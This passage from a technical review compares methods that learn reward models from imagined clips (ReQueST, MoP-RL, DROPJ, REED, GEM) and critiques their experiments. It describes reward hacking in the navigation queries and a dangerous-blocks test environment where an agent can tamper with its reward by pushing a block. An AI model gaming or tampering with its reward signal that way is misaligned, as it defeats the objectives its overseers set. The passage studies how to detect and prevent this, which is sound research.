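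Training begins with a few labelled demonstrations of mediocre behaviour. In each round, ReQueST builds one clip per acquisition function, the person labels every transition, and all four networks train again. The clips also help the person decide when to stop. By then, the highest-scoring clips should look good, the lowest-scoring ones should look bad, and the uncertain ones should be hard for the person to judge too.

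### What the experiments show

Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST on three tasks, all with simulated users and three random seeds per result. They compared it with two methods in which the users gave feedback only on real behaviour. One method collected that behaviour with an agent that maximised reward under the current reward model, and the other used an agent that acted at random.

The simplest task, classifying handwritten digits, involves no sequence of actions. The training environment contained only the digits 5 to 9 and the test environment only 0 to 4. ReQueST generated images using only the uncertainty and novelty functions, and a program labelled them. ReQueST did much better than a method that drew its images from the training environment, but the design made this almost certain, because that method had no labelled images of 0 to 4, while ReQueST's image generator had trained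 on all ten digits.

In the navigation task, the agent moves around a square map towards a goal and has to avoid a trap. A state consists of just two coordinates, but the map is continuous, so the task isn't a gridworld. In training the agent starts at (0, 0), far from the trap. In the test it starts at (1, 1), with the trap between it and the goal. ReQueST's reward model detected every unsafe state in the evaluation data, and its agent never entered the trap. The reward models of the methods confined to real trajectories detected none, and their agents got caught 75% of the time.

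The navigation queries also show how ReQueST can correct reward hacking. The demonstrations contained neutral states near the start and good ones further up and to the right. The reward model extrapolated from these to predict even higher rewards further in that direction, so the first reward-maximising queries were in the far corner, past the goal. The simulated user labelled them neutral. Later reward-maximising queries clustered inside the goal and reward-minimising ones inside the trap, while queries chosen for the reward model's uncertainty lay along the edges of both.

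However, Reddy and colleagues designed the task so that the rival methods would rarely encounter the trap. When they tested the digit and navigation reward models in the training environment instead, ReQueST did about as well as the rival methods or worse. Real trajectories were better training data in that case because they came from the situations in the test.

The navigation task also didn't test a learned environment model. Reddy and colleagues wrote the dynamics by hand, adding the chosen velocity and some noise to the old position. Each query was a single transition from the start to any point on the map, and the program labelled it by checking whether that point lay inside the goal or the trap. This amounts to asking a user about points on a map whose dangers they already know. The result shows that a learner can acquire a correct label for a place the agent has never visited, but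 not that an environment model could depict an unvisited danger well enough for a person to recognise it.

Car Racing is a fairer test, since training and testing used the same kinds of starting positions and ReQueST had to learn the environment model from images. ReQueST scored higher than both rival methods. Reddy and colleagues attribute this mostly to the rival methods' repetitive clips. These seldom showed the car off the road, so the reward models trained on them distinguished poorly between the three labels. But a program labelled the imagined frames in this test as well, and Kazantzidis and colleagues doubt that this can work, because the game's scoring rule applies to the real game and not to a learned simulation.

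These comparisons mix two advantages, because ReQueST used imagined behaviour and also selected which behaviour to show people. To separate them, Reddy and colleagues tested another baseline that used the same generative model but picked clips at random. ReQueST learned faster than this baseline on digits and navigation and scored clearly higher in Car Racing. In navigation, random points on the map will include some in the trap, so much of ReQueST's advantage over methods limited to real trajectories must have come from being able to show people any point. In Car Racing, random steering and braking rarely produce an informative clip, so careful selection matters more.

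### Realistic or informative clips

The best value of $\lambda$ differed between tasks. On digits, an intermediate value worked best. In navigation, $\lambda = 0$ was necessary for learning the task, while in Car Racing, $\lambda = \infty$ gave the highest score.

The setup of the navigation experiment determined its result. Reddy and colleagues tried only the two extremes, and describe the task as a sanity check in which $\lambda = 0$ should do best and $\lambda = \infty$ should fail. The agent moves at most 0.01 per step on a map with sides of length 1, and each query lasts one step, so a feasible query can't leave the starting corner. Crossing the map diagonally takes about 141 steps. Feasible clips of that length could have reached the trap, but the experiment didn't include them. It therefore shows that a one-step query has to break the laws of motion to reach a distant trap, but it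 doesn't show that unrealistic clips are more informative than realistic ones.

The design also favoured realism in Car Racing, though less completely. The car met the same kinds of situations in training and testing, so strange clips were of little use. They were also hard to understand, and at first the optimiser produced incomprehensible clips even when $\lambda$ was high. Reddy and colleagues then fixed the starting state to a recorded one and let the optimiser choose only the actions and how to weight the five possible outcomes the environment model predicted at each step. This made the clips more comprehensible, but $\lambda = \infty$ still gave the best results. With $\lambda = 0$, the novelty clips showed the car heading for the white void beyond the edge of the map.

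Reddy and colleagues suggest that users find such clips difficult to interpret and label. That is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it because a program did the labelling. Testing the trade-off with real people would require measuring how often they mislabel clips or decline to answer at each value of $\lambda$.

For video tasks, realistic clips that start from unusual recorded states seem a better default than impossible ones. A clip that starts in a skid can show something rare without the car teleporting. When Rahtz and colleagues took ReQueST into 3D, they also optimised only the actions, and after a first round of random clips they kept only the high-reward and low-reward queries. The optimisation can still be slow. When Kazantzidis and colleagues reran ReQueST in Car Racing, each 50-step clip took over three minutes, so in their own method a person makes the clips by playing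 inside the learned simulator.

### Which acquisition functions mattered

Reddy and colleagues also removed the acquisition functions one at a time. The function whose removal hurt most depended on the task.

| Task | Effect of removing a function | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | Removing uncertainty hurt; removing novelty hurt early on but helped later | Novel images came to resemble digits that already had labels |
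| Navigation | Only removing uncertainty hurt | Disagreement marked the edges of the goal and the trap |
| Car Racing | Removing low predicted reward hurt most | Unsafe driving is rare unless the learner looks for it |

In Car Racing, too, a reasonable formula produced a dull clip. The most novel behaviour was a stationary car, because the training data mostly showed the car moving. The uncertainty function produced better clips, in which the car drove to the edge of the road and slowed down.

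Removing one function at a time can hide overlap between them. In navigation, the high-reward function exposed the false belief about the far corner, yet removing it did no harm, presumably because the other functions also produced queries about that area. The result is therefore weak support for using only two of the four functions in a new task. The low-reward query looks like the safest to keep where dangers are rare, but the evidence for this comes from one task with three runs per setting.

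### Taking pairs from the planner

ReQueST needs a label on every transition, so a 50-step clip requires about 50 labels. Reddy and colleagues say that comparisons could replace these labels, and Liu and colleagues built a method that uses comparisons, called MoP-RL. MoP-RL also avoids the separate search for clips by reusing those the cross-entropy planner already generates.

The planner's first batch of action sequences is varied. Some might take the car onto the grass, stop it, or take the bend well. By the last batch, nearly all the sequences take the bend in the same way, and two clips could be so alike that a person's choice between them would be unreliable. Liu and colleagues therefore save clips from every batch at one random moment in each episode, choosing from the top scorers in the last batch and the lower scorers in the earlier ones. If the reward model has learned to reward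 bad behaviour, the last batch will contain it, and the person can reject it.

MoP-RL then chooses the pairs with the highest information gain. Let $P_i$ be the probability that network $i$ gives to the person preferring the first clip, and let $\bar P$ be the average over the $m$ networks. Then

$$I = H(\bar P) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} H(P_i), \qquad H(P) = -P \log_2 P - (1-P)\log_2(1-P).$$

$H$ measures the uncertainty of an answer in bits. If half the networks say 90% and half say 10%, the gain is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. If they all say 50%, it is zero, because the networks agree that the person could go either way. With equally weighted networks, this is the same calculation as ReQueST's disagreement score, applied to a comparison instead of a label. (The earlier score of 0.37 is 0.53 bits in units of natural logarithms.)

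ReQueST and MoP-RL differ mainly in where their candidate clips come from. ReQueST builds a clip to maximise the score, while MoP-RL picks from clips its planner has already generated. MoP-RL's approach takes almost no extra computation, but every clip starts from a state the agent has reached and lasts no longer than the planner looks ahead, so a trap beyond that distance won't appear in any pair. To widen the search, the planner adds a bonus for states unlike those the agent has already visited. Liu and colleagues also present their queries' use of the reward learned so far as an advantage. ReQueST's high-reward and low-reward queries use it too, though its agent doesn't act until training is over.

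MoP-RL can also train the reward model before anyone answers a question. It first trains a policy to imitate a few mediocre demonstrations, then runs this policy inside the environment model with different amounts of noise. At a noise level of 0.2, for example, the agent takes a random action one time in five. Of two trajectories from the same start, the method labels the less noisy one as better, and it ranks the demonstrations above all the imitations. These automatic comparisons train the reward model through the usual Bradley-Terry loss. More noise probably makes behaviour worse on average, but the label can be wrong for a particular pair. Noisy actions may also take the imagined trajectory into states that the environment model predicts badly, and nobody checks these trajectories.

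### What MoP-RL's results can support

Liu and colleagues compared MoP-RL with PEBBLE on the maze (seen as coordinates or as an image) and the itch-scratching robot, but not on the backflip. A program answered every preference comparison without mistakes. For each method, the table shows the real trajectories used to explore or to learn an environment model separately from those used while learning the reward. The maze results are success rates over 16 tests, and the itch results are average true rewards.

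| Task and number of comparisons | Method | Trajectories before reward learning | Trajectories during reward learning | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze from coordinates, 60 | PEBBLE | 150 | 50 | 6% |
| | PEBBLE | 150 | 100 | 81% |
| | MoP-RL | 1,000 | 18 | 0% |
| | MoP-RL | 1,000 | 24 | 56% |
| | MoP-RL with two demonstrations | 1,000 | 18 | 100% |
| Maze from images, 1,000 | PEBBLE | 5,000 | 3,300 | 0% |
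| | MoP-RL | 2,000 | 800 | 25% |
| | MoP-RL with ten demonstrations | 2,000 | 800 | 69% |
| Itch scratching, 80 | PEBBLE | 150 | 100 | −46.1 |
| | MoP-RL | 2,500 | 8 | −26.9 |

Pre-training had the clearest effect. In the coordinate maze, two demonstrations raised the success rate after 18 trajectories from 0% to 100%. Demonstrations also helped in the image maze. PEBBLE had no demonstrations, so the versions of MoP-RL that used them had extra information.

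The table gives weaker evidence about the choice of queries. PEBBLE differs from MoP-RL in its learning algorithm as well as in the source of its clips, and Liu and colleagues had to adapt it to work from images, which its designers had not tested. Both methods also received the same number of comparisons, so the results show a better return for that number of answers on the image and itch tasks, but not how few answers would have been enough. To test the selection rule itself, a researcher would keep the environment model, planner and reward network the same, and compare pairs chosen by information gain with pairs drawn at random from the same pool.

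Information gain can also favour the wrong questions. Suppose the reward model's predictions are very uncertain about whether people prefer the car to spin on the grass or reverse across it. An answer would reveal a lot about the reward, but the best policy does neither, so the value of information is zero. Pace and colleagues argue that the learner should instead narrow down the set of policies that might be best. Their method, Sim-OPRL, selects comparisons that would separate these candidates, and still penalises uncertain predictions when choosing the final policy. They report that this is more efficient than maximising information about the reward, in line with earlier work that allowed interaction with the environment. In the trap grid, Sim-OPRL would have people judge whether the trap is bad before they judge any behaviour that both candidate routes avoid.

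### ReQueST as a baseline for spatial goals

Netanyahu, Shu and colleagues (2022) tested ReQueST on a different problem in *Discovering Generalizable Spatial Goal Representations via Graph-based Active Reward Learning*. An agent watches someone arrange a few shapes on a 2D surface and has to achieve the same goal from a different starting arrangement. If a triangle ends up between a circle and a square, the agent can't tell from one demonstration whether the goal was to put it between them or just close to the square.

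Their method, GEM, represents the goal as a graph of important relationships between pairs of objects. It proposes a change, such as dropping the link between the triangle and the square, and trains a new reward function on that basis. It then looks for an arrangement that the new function scores highly and the old one doesn't:

$$s_{\text{query}} = \arg\max_s \; \big[ R_{\text{new}}(s) - 0.2\, R_{\text{old}}(s) \big].$$

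In this example, GEM might move the square far away and ask whether the result is still acceptable. If the person says yes, GEM keeps the change. The feedback is a yes or no about one arrangement, not a pairwise preference.

On eight tasks with a simulated user, ReQueST never learned a reward that worked in the new arrangement, while GEM improved greatly over its starting point and learned meaningful versions of the intended relationships. On a ninth task, three people each answered 30 queries for each method, and GEM again did much better. People have rarely answered queries from any version of ReQueST, but this version was heavily modified. Netanyahu and colleagues gave it the true physics simulator instead of a learned environment model, removed the "unsafe" label, and limited each query to one state, sampled relative to the previous state. They also trained its reward model on the expert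 demonstration first.

GEM also benefited from a built-in assumption that a relationship might survive rotating a pair of objects or changing the distance between them, though it had to learn which of these applied. It could then generate many arrangements with the same reward from one accepted arrangement. Versions of GEM without the graph search or without these transformations solved only some of the eight tasks, so much of its success came from how it represented the goal. The query formula also mattered, since a version that ignored the old reward function failed on some tasks.

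GEM and ReQueST also received different amounts of training. Netanyahu and colleagues report 5,000 network updates per query for GEM, but only ten training steps for every four queries for ReQueST, after 1,000 steps of pre-training. If one step is one update, 30 queries gave GEM 150,000 updates and ReQueST about 70 beyond pre-training. The comparison is good evidence that GEM suits these tasks, but it can't show whether ReQueST failed because its queries were poorly chosen or because it learned too little from the answers.

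## Collecting feedback from real people and fitting the reward model

People must judge the selected clips before the reward model can learn from them. They can give each frame a state label (good, unsafe or neutral), draw a reward curve, or choose between two clips. Rahtz and colleagues used reward curves in their 3D task, where state labels failed. Kazantzidis and colleagues also ask for the reason behind each choice between clips. The times below come from their Car Racing experiments.

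| Feedback | Most that one answer can tell the reward model | Average time per answer | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| State label | One of three options (1.6 bits) about one frame | 1.7 seconds | The frame doesn't show enough to choose a label |
| Reward curve | A number for every frame of a clip | Not timed | The same height means different things in different clips |
| Pairwise preference | One of two options (1 bit) about two whole clips | 7.1 seconds, or 7.4 if ties are allowed | Close calls, such as a zigzag against a slow but steady drive |
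| Preference with a reason | One of five labels (2.3 bits) about two whole clips | 7.9 seconds | Disagreement about where "unsafe" begins |

A person can give 36 state labels a minute, which carry up to 57 bits, compared with about 8 bits a minute for preferences and 18 for preferences with reasons. But most labels repeat the one before, because a car that is on the grass in one frame is nearly always on it in the next. In about an hour, a person can label 2,200 frames or give 500 preferences that cover 20,000 frames, some of them more than once.

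The labels were also partly guesses. A frame was "good" if the car had reached a new patch of road, but the imagined frames didn't show the patches clearly, so the person labeling them had to infer progress from how hard the car was accelerating and whether the next bend looked closer.

Unlike a single preference, a reward curve can show that danger begins before the car touches the grass. However, the person has to use the same scale in every clip, and *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) notes that people struggle to give reliable numerical rewards.

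### Why a simulated user can mislead

A program that answers from the game's own reward function can judge any number of comparisons at little expense, but it can't judge imagined clips because the reward function isn't defined on them. The Car Racing rule checks which patch the wheels are touching and whether the car has been there before, and the game keeps a record of both. In Kazantzidis and colleagues' experiments, an imagined state is a list of 32 numbers that encode a picture and 256 that hold the memory. It contains no record of visited patches, so the rule can't be applied to it.

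Reddy and colleagues' simulated user for this game was therefore a separate model, trained on many expert and random drives in the real game. Its labels for blurred or impossible frames are extrapolations, much like the predictions of the reward model they were meant to train.

Researchers can avoid the problem in a maze where a state is a pair of coordinates, since the rule applies to any coordinates. They can also replay the imagined actions in the real game and score the result, but then the program judges a different drive from the one a person would see. If the environment model wrongly keeps the car on the road, the program gives a low score to a clip that a person would approve, and the experiment misses the false approvals that imagined clips can cause.

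Simulated users also make different mistakes from real people. Metcalf and colleagues used a standard set of six simulated users, including one that reverses 10% of its answers at random and one that discards 10% at random. Kazantzidis and colleagues gave two people the same 600 queries. Both skipped 172 of them (29%), often because the clip was ambiguous or contained something the environment model had hallucinated. Where both gave an answer, they disagreed on 2% of pairs with unsafe driving and 23% of pairs without it. A simulated user that errs on 10% of all pairs therefore probably makes too many mistakes about danger and too few about driving style.

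### Five minutes of driving and an hour of questions

Kazantzidis and colleagues designed their method, DROPJ, for real people. For Car Racing it has four steps.

1. **Learn the environment model.** The researchers drove 600 episodes of 1,000 steps in the real game, mostly safely but sometimes off the road on purpose. An encoder and a recurrent predictor, like those of Ha and Schmidhuber, then trained on the recordings for about ten hours on one graphics processor.
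2. **Drive inside the model.** The decoder draws each predicted frame on a screen, and a person steers with the arrow keys. They drive ten episodes of about 30 seconds, and deliberately visit the grass in some of them.
3. **Collect preferences and reasons.** A program draws random pairs of 20-step clips from those ten episodes. It asks whether each clip is safe and, only if both are, which one the person prefers. The person can skip any pair that is unclear.
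4. **Plan.** The planner imagines 15 action sequences of 15 steps each, such as turning left for ten steps and then going straight for five. It executes four steps of the best sequence before replanning.

The answers in step 3 determine the label $\mu$ in the usual cross-entropy loss. If only the first clip is safe, $\mu = 1$, and if only the second is safe, $\mu = 0$. If both are safe, $\mu$ is 0.75 when the first is preferred, 0.25 when the second is preferred, and 0.5 for a tie. If neither is safe, $\mu = 0.5$.

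The lower weight matters because of what each label asks the reward model to predict. The loss for a label of 0.75 is smallest when the predicted probability is also 0.75, and under the Bradley-Terry formula this means a difference in returns of

$$\ln\frac{0.75}{0.25} = 1.1.$$

Once a fast, safe clip scores 1.1 points more than a slow, safe one, training stops widening the gap. When a safe clip is compared with an unsafe one, the label is 1 and the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so training keeps widening it.

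Without reasons, both kinds of preference would have a label of 1, so adding the reason leaves the safety preferences unchanged and weakens all the others. The researcher chooses how much to weaken them, just as the researcher sets the reward for "unsafe" in ReQueST. People report which clips are unsafe, but not how much speed they would give up to avoid the grass.

### What the car learned

Kazantzidis and colleagues compared their method, DROPJ, with ReQueST and with versions of DROPJ that used state labels or plain preferences. This time a person answered ReQueST's queries instead of a program. The team scored each trained car on ten randomly generated tracks.

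Each 50-step clip took 3 minutes and 14 seconds to compute, so a person would have waited four hours for the 75 clips used for ReQueST's best model, in addition to the time spent labelling. Driving inside the environment model took five minutes in total. The driven clips were also more varied, scoring 25.6 on a measure of diversity, compared with 14.4 for the optimised ones. These times exclude step 1, which both methods need. Recording 600 real episodes at the speed of the imagined ones would take about five hours.

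With state labels as the feedback in both cases, the driven clips led to higher average returns than the optimised ones at every number of labels tested, but the evidence is weak. The one-sided test gave $p = 0.06$, and a two-sided test would give about 0.12. An earlier conference paper by Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, *Safe Reward Learning from Human Preferences and Justifications*, called the difference in return between ReQueST and every other method significant, which these figures don't support. The saving in computing time is much clearer than any improvement in driving.

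Preferences had a stronger advantage over state labels. With 20 minutes of feedback each, every version that used preferences earned considerably higher returns than the version that used labels. In the comparison of the best models, DROPJ beat state labels on return with $p = 0.0002$. But the label version also used clips of 50 steps instead of 20, a different kind of reward model, and a planner that looked 25 steps ahead instead of 15. The experiment therefore shows that the preference method as a whole worked better, but not how much of the improvement came from asking for preferences.

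Reasons made the car safer and slower. The conference paper gives average results for several pairs of weights, all with 500 queries.

| Weight for other preferences | Weight for safety preferences | Return | Steps on grass or kerb |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (equivalent to giving no reasons) | 2,423 | 6.3% |
| 0.75 | 1 | 2,097 | 0.0% |
| 0.6 | 1 | 1,986 | 0.2% |
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 1,332 | 11.7% |
| 0.6 | 0.75 | 1,082 | 21.4% |

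With weights of 0.75 and 1, the return fell by 13%, which under the game's scoring rule means the car covered about 210 patches instead of 249. This car slowed down before bends, while the car trained without reasons often kept going and briefly ran onto the grass or spun. Both the fall in return ($p = 0.006$) and the drop in time on the grass ($p = 0.02$) were larger than chance would usually produce.

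For comparison, a model-free agent trained on the game's true reward reached a return of about 2,800, but it drove on the grass for roughly 50,000 steps during training. DROPJ's agent never drove on the grass in the real game during training, so the only real unsafe driving was in the recordings.

### How far to trust one person's answers

One person gave the answers behind the main results. The ten trials show how a trained car's score varies between tracks, but not how it would change with another person or another round of training. Kazantzidis and colleagues also used returns and time on the grass to pick the best number of answers for each method, then ran the significance tests on those best models. This tends to make every method look better than it is, and it makes the $p$-values less reliable than they look.

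A second person then answered all the DROPJ queries, and the resulting car scored 2,086 on average and never touched the grass. Both people followed detailed instructions to label any clip with grass in it unsafe, to prefer a car that went further, and to prefer a well-taken sharp bend to uneventful driving. Their agreement shows that people can apply such rules to imagined clips, but not that people without those instructions would want the same things from a car.

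Kazantzidis and colleagues also deliberately corrupted the first person's answers. When they randomly changed 60% of the answers about pairs with only safe driving, the DROPJ car's return fell a little, but it still almost never touched the grass. The cars trained without reasons got much worse. In DROPJ such an error can only turn a 0.75 into a 0.25, whereas without reasons it turns a 1 into a 0.

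Errors about danger did far more harm. DROPJ partly withstood wrong answers to up to 10% of the pairs with unsafe driving, but it broke down above 15%, and the other versions collapsed too. The table of weights helps explain why. Over many similar pairs, reversing 10% of the safety preferences has the same average effect on the loss as lowering their weight from 1 to 0.9. In both cases, training stops widening the gap between a safe clip and an unsafe one when it reaches $\ln 9$, or 2.2 points. With a weight of 0.9, the car spent 11.7% of its time on the grass.

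The two people disagreed on only 2% of these pairs, well below the breaking point. But that figure excludes the 32 pairs with unsafe driving that one person answered and the other skipped. Without a skip button, people would have had to guess, and the error rate would probably have been higher.

To catch mistakes, a program can compare each new answer with the predictions of several reward models trained on answers already checked, and ask the person to look again if the answer and the predictions differ. In a preliminary test with errors inserted afterwards, this caught obvious slips. People may change a correct answer to match a mistaken model, so the researcher should also keep the original answers.

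### Is the safety "theorem" a proof?

Kazantzidis and colleagues state as a theorem that reward models learned with safety reasons "prioritise safe behaviour over other performance objectives". The only condition is that the weight for safety is higher than the weight for other preferences and both are above 0.5. Their proof uses the slope of the loss, $|\hat P - \mu|$. When the model is undecided ($\hat P = 0.5$), the slope is 0.5 for a safety preference labelled 1 and 0.25 for a speed preference labelled 0.75, so the safety preference has twice the effect.

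This is correct for an undecided model, but it doesn't prove the theorem. Once $\hat P$ rises above 0.875, the speed preference has the larger slope. At 0.9, the slopes are 0.1 for the safety preference and 0.15 for the speed preference. The argument also compares single answers, while training adds up all of them. Three hundred speed preferences with a slope of 0.25 outweigh a hundred safety preferences with a slope of 0.5. Of the queries that both people saw and at least one answered, three-quarters involved unsafe driving, so safety preferences were also more numerous. That depended on how someone chose to drive in step 2, not on the weights.

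The proof also doesn't define what it means for a reward model to "prioritise" safety, or account for what the planner does with the rewards. The experiments show that the condition isn't enough for safe driving. Weights of 0.75 and 0.9 satisfy it, yet the car trained with those weights spent nearly twice as much time on the grass as the car trained without reasons.

A better argument compares the difference in returns that each label trains the reward model toward. A weight of 1 lets the penalty for unsafe driving keep growing, while a weight of 0.75 limits the bonus for speed to 1.1 points per clip. This explains why the safest cars in the table all had a safety weight of 1. The argument applies only to clips like those in the training data, and a planner can find others.

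### Several dangers at once

Obstacle Car Racing adds potholes that slow the car and other cars that it can hit. The person now names the most serious problem in either clip and then picks the better clip. If $w_k$ is the weight for that problem, the label is

$$\mu = \begin{cases} w_k & \text{if they prefer the first clip} \\ 0.5 & \text{if they have no preference} \\ 1 - w_k & \text{if they prefer the second clip.} \end{cases}$$

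If one clip shows both a crash and driving on grass, only the crash weight counts. The full task needed 800 recorded episodes, half an hour of driving inside the model, and 1,500 queries at 9 seconds each (nearly four hours). People also had to skip more pairs because the environment model produced more hallucinations.

With potholes but no other cars, lowering the weight for other preferences to 0.75 again made driving safer. It also raised the return, because a car trained with equal weights got stuck in potholes more often. With both potholes and cars, the same change reduced collisions but increased the time on grass and the number of potholes hit. Kazantzidis and colleagues think this happened because people had marked down clips in which the car was merely heading for an obstacle. Those answers counted among the other preferences, so lowering the weight also reduced the influence of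 some feedback about danger.

Small changes in the weights had large effects. When the researchers lowered the weights for potholes and cars from 1 to 0.98, the car hardly ever touched the grass but hit more potholes and other cars. The size of the effect makes sense because a label of 1 sets no limit on the difference in returns, while a label of 0.98 is best fit by a difference of 3.9. Lowering only the weight for collisions also made the car hit more potholes, because other cars knocked it into them. Researchers therefore have to test how the car drives with a given set of weights, and can't just treat the weights as a ranking of what matters most.

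### What the reward model had learned

To see how much the results depended on the environment model, Kazantzidis and colleagues retrained it for the original Car Racing task on 25 recorded episodes instead of 600, then repeated the driving and the questions. The new model could barely render a bend, but the DROPJ car lost very little return and still kept to the road. The car trained without reasons got worse, though less than the researchers had expected. With ten episodes, neither car managed more than trivial driving.

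Short plans and frequent replanning probably helped, because the model had to predict only the next stretch of road accurately rather than a whole lap. This tolerance for model error may not extend to harder tasks. In Obstacle Car Racing, the method normally needed more recordings.

The researchers also changed the game after training. The cars could drive the track in the opposite direction and handle a wider road. On a narrower road, the car trained without reasons needed adjustments to its planner, while the DROPJ car tried to stay on the road even when it barely fitted. Changing the colour of only the road or only the grass did little harm, but changing both made the driving much worse.

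Kazantzidis and colleagues conclude that the reward model had most likely learned to link grey with safety and green with danger. The model can still distinguish the two surfaces as long as one of them keeps its colour. This is another form of the trap problem. The road was grey in every clip, so the answers fit a reward for roads and a reward for grey equally well. A few clips with a differently coloured road might have separated the two.

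The colour test doesn't prove that the reward model was at fault. The encoder and the predictor had not been trained on the new colours either, and may have turned the unfamiliar picture into a meaningless code before the reward model scored it. Whichever component was at fault, good driving on new tracks had not shown that the car recognised a road by anything other than its colour.

### Teaching the reward model what actions do

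Most preference learners train the reward model only on the clips that people have judged, although the agent's other experience contains plenty of information about the effects of actions. Metcalf and colleagues use this experience in REED (Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics), which uses prediction only to give the reward model a better description of each state and action. The agent acts in the ordinary simulator, and REED shows people no imagined clips.

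One network turns the current state and action into a code $z^{sa}_t$. From this code, a simple layer predicts the code of the next state, $\hat z^{s}_{t+1}$. In outline, one version of REED minimises

$$-\cos\left(\hat z^{s}_{t+1},\, z^{s}_{t+1}\right),$$

which is lowest when the predicted and actual codes point in the same direction. The other version, called contrastive, has to pick out the true next state from a set of candidates. Both train on every transition the agent has experienced. The reward is then a simple function of $z^{sa}_t$, fitted to the preferences in the usual way. If braking hard and turning sharply both end in a skid, they should get similar codes, so a preference against one also lowers the reward for the other.

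Metcalf and colleagues report that REED with 50 preferences matched existing approaches with 500 on three simulated locomotion tasks. Programs supplied all the preferences. The table gives each agent's return, averaged over training, as a fraction of the return of an agent trained on the true reward. For each task, it compares the better of REED's two versions with PEBBLE, the method REED builds on.

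| Task | PEBBLE, 50 preferences | REED, 50 preferences | PEBBLE, 500 preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker | 0.21 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Four-legged walker | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Running cheetah | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.86 |

REED clearly improved on PEBBLE when both used 50 preferences. The claim that REED with 50 preferences matched PEBBLE with 500 is less well supported, since REED scored higher on one task and lower on two. Each score averages ten runs that varied widely, so these differences could be due to chance, but the data don't show that the methods are equal.

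REED's result for the four-legged walker with 50 preferences is also in doubt. The paper's summary gives 83%, but its main results list 0.65 and 0.31 for the two versions of REED. An earlier workshop paper by Metcalf, Sarabia and Theobald (2022), *Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics Improves Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, lists 0.83 for the contrastive version. The later paper lists the same 0.83, with the same spread, under a rival method. An error in copying the table would explain this, and REED's result would then be better than the table suggests.

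Metcalf and colleagues used 2,500 to 20,000 preferences on two tasks in which a robot arm moves objects, and the gains were smaller. The cosine version often failed completely. Successive states in these tasks look very similar, so the network could minimize the loss by giving every state the same code, which is perfectly predictable but carries no information about the state.

Metcalf and colleagues also checked whether the gains came from learning about dynamics. REED processes states and actions separately before combining them, so they tested this network design without the prediction task. On the walkers, the design alone made little difference, which supports their explanation. But in the button-pressing task it scored higher than contrastive REED at every number of preferences (for example, 0.58 against 0.49 with 2,500), so the design may explain the improvement over PEBBLE there.

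REED uses predictions to get more out of preferences, whereas *RENEW*, from 2026, uses preferences to improve predictions.

DROPJ may already get some of REED's benefit. Its reward model takes the environment model's code and memory as input instead of pictures, and these come from networks trained to compress frames and predict what follows. To measure how much this helps, a researcher could train a second reward model on the decoded pictures, using the same 500 answers, and compare the two on preferences that neither was trained on.

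## A complete test in a 3D environment, step by step

In Car Racing, a person sees the track from above, and a few frames show most of what matters. A household robot would see the room through its own camera, and anything it turned away from would leave the picture. Rahtz and colleagues tested whether ReQueST could work in a first-person 3D world with people supplying all the data. Reddy and colleagues had not tested this, since their recordings came from random driving and a program labelled the clips. In 3D, the predicted video might be too poor for people to judge, or the method might need an impractical amount of human work.

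### Apples near a cliff and apples near blocks

The agent moves around an arena with three apples. Two lie in the open, and the third is behind a gate that opens when the agent steps on a switch. The agent eats an apple by getting close to it. The agent sees colour images of 96 × 72 pixels and can move forwards or backwards and turn left or right. An episode ends when the agent eats the apple behind the gate or after 900 steps, about 15 seconds of play. Wall and floor colours change between episodes, so a reward model can't treat one floor colour as a sign of safety, as the Car Racing model probably did with grey.

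In the cliff-edge task, the arena has no walls. A fall counts as unsafe and ends the episode.

The dangerous-blocks task tests whether the agent tampers with its own reward signal. The distance between two red blocks determines the reward. At one metre the reward is 0, and each extra metre adds a point. To reward the agent, the game moves one block further from the other. If the agent bumps into that block, the game puts it back on the next step. But if the agent pushes the other block a metre further away, it gets an extra point on every step until the episode ends. With 600 steps left, that adds up to 600 points, compared with 3 for eating all the apples. Any contact with a block counts as unsafe.

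Each task comes in three sizes, which makes six environments. The apples are the same distance from the agent's starting point in every size, but the edges or blocks are further away in the larger arenas, so staying safe is hardest in the smallest ones.

### Recording the world

Twenty contractors explored the arenas for eight hours each, trying not to fall or touch a block. Rahtz and colleagues asked them to explore as thoroughly as possible by visiting every part of the arena, looking at things from many angles, walking backwards, and sometimes ignoring the apples or the switch. A keyboard can only turn a movement on or off, so the software varied the size of each movement at random. This made the controls jerky, but it meant the environment model could learn from the full range of actions that a planner might later try.

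The work was dull, and some contractors spent whole recordings standing idle or walking in a straight line. The researchers checked for these by counting how often the actions changed. They also used the game's true rewards to check that enough recordings showed someone eating an apple. A team working with a real robot would not have these rewards, so Rahtz and colleagues suggest training classifiers to recognise the important situations instead.

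The environment model has 50 million parameters in three parts. An encoder turns the episode's frames so far into a memory, a second network updates that memory for each action, and a decoder generates the resulting image. Training compared predicted pixels with real ones up to 150 steps ahead, further than the planner later planned. Each of the six environments needed its own model, which took about two weeks to train on eight graphics processors.

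In the blocks task, the agent always starts in one of two places, facing the centre, so that the first frame shows the blocks. The model only has information about what has appeared in earlier frames, so it would otherwise generate blocks in arbitrary positions.

### Drawing the rewards

For the first round of feedback, the environment model generated 500 clips from random actions. A contractor moved the mouse across each 50-frame clip and drew a curve whose height gave the reward at every moment, from −1 to 1. The instructions set the reward at 0 when no apple was in view, 0.25 when an apple was distant, and 1 when an apple was right in front of the agent. As soon as the agent got too close to the edge or a block, the curve had to drop straight to −1, even if an apple was near.

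The reward model takes a single predicted image and outputs a number. Training minimised the squared difference between that number and the height of the curve. About 40% of the training examples came from frames close to an apple and 30% from frames close to a hazard, because both were rare. In the second round, the researchers used this reward model to find 100 clips with high predicted reward and 100 with low. A contractor drew curves for those too, and the researchers retrained the reward model.

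| Stage | Data | People | Their time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | 15,000 recordings, about 10 million frames | 20 contractors | 160 hours |
| First round of curves | 500 clips | 1 contractor | 8 hours |
| Second round of curves | 200 clips | 1 contractor | 2 hours |

The published time figures are slightly inconsistent. The paper also reports about 90 seconds per curve, and at that speed 700 curves would take 17.5 hours, not 10. The curve figures probably also cover only one environment, since in every environment about 10 of the 500 random clips showed the agent eating an apple. If so, the six environments needed about 60 hours of drawing. Either way, exploration took far more human time than feedback.

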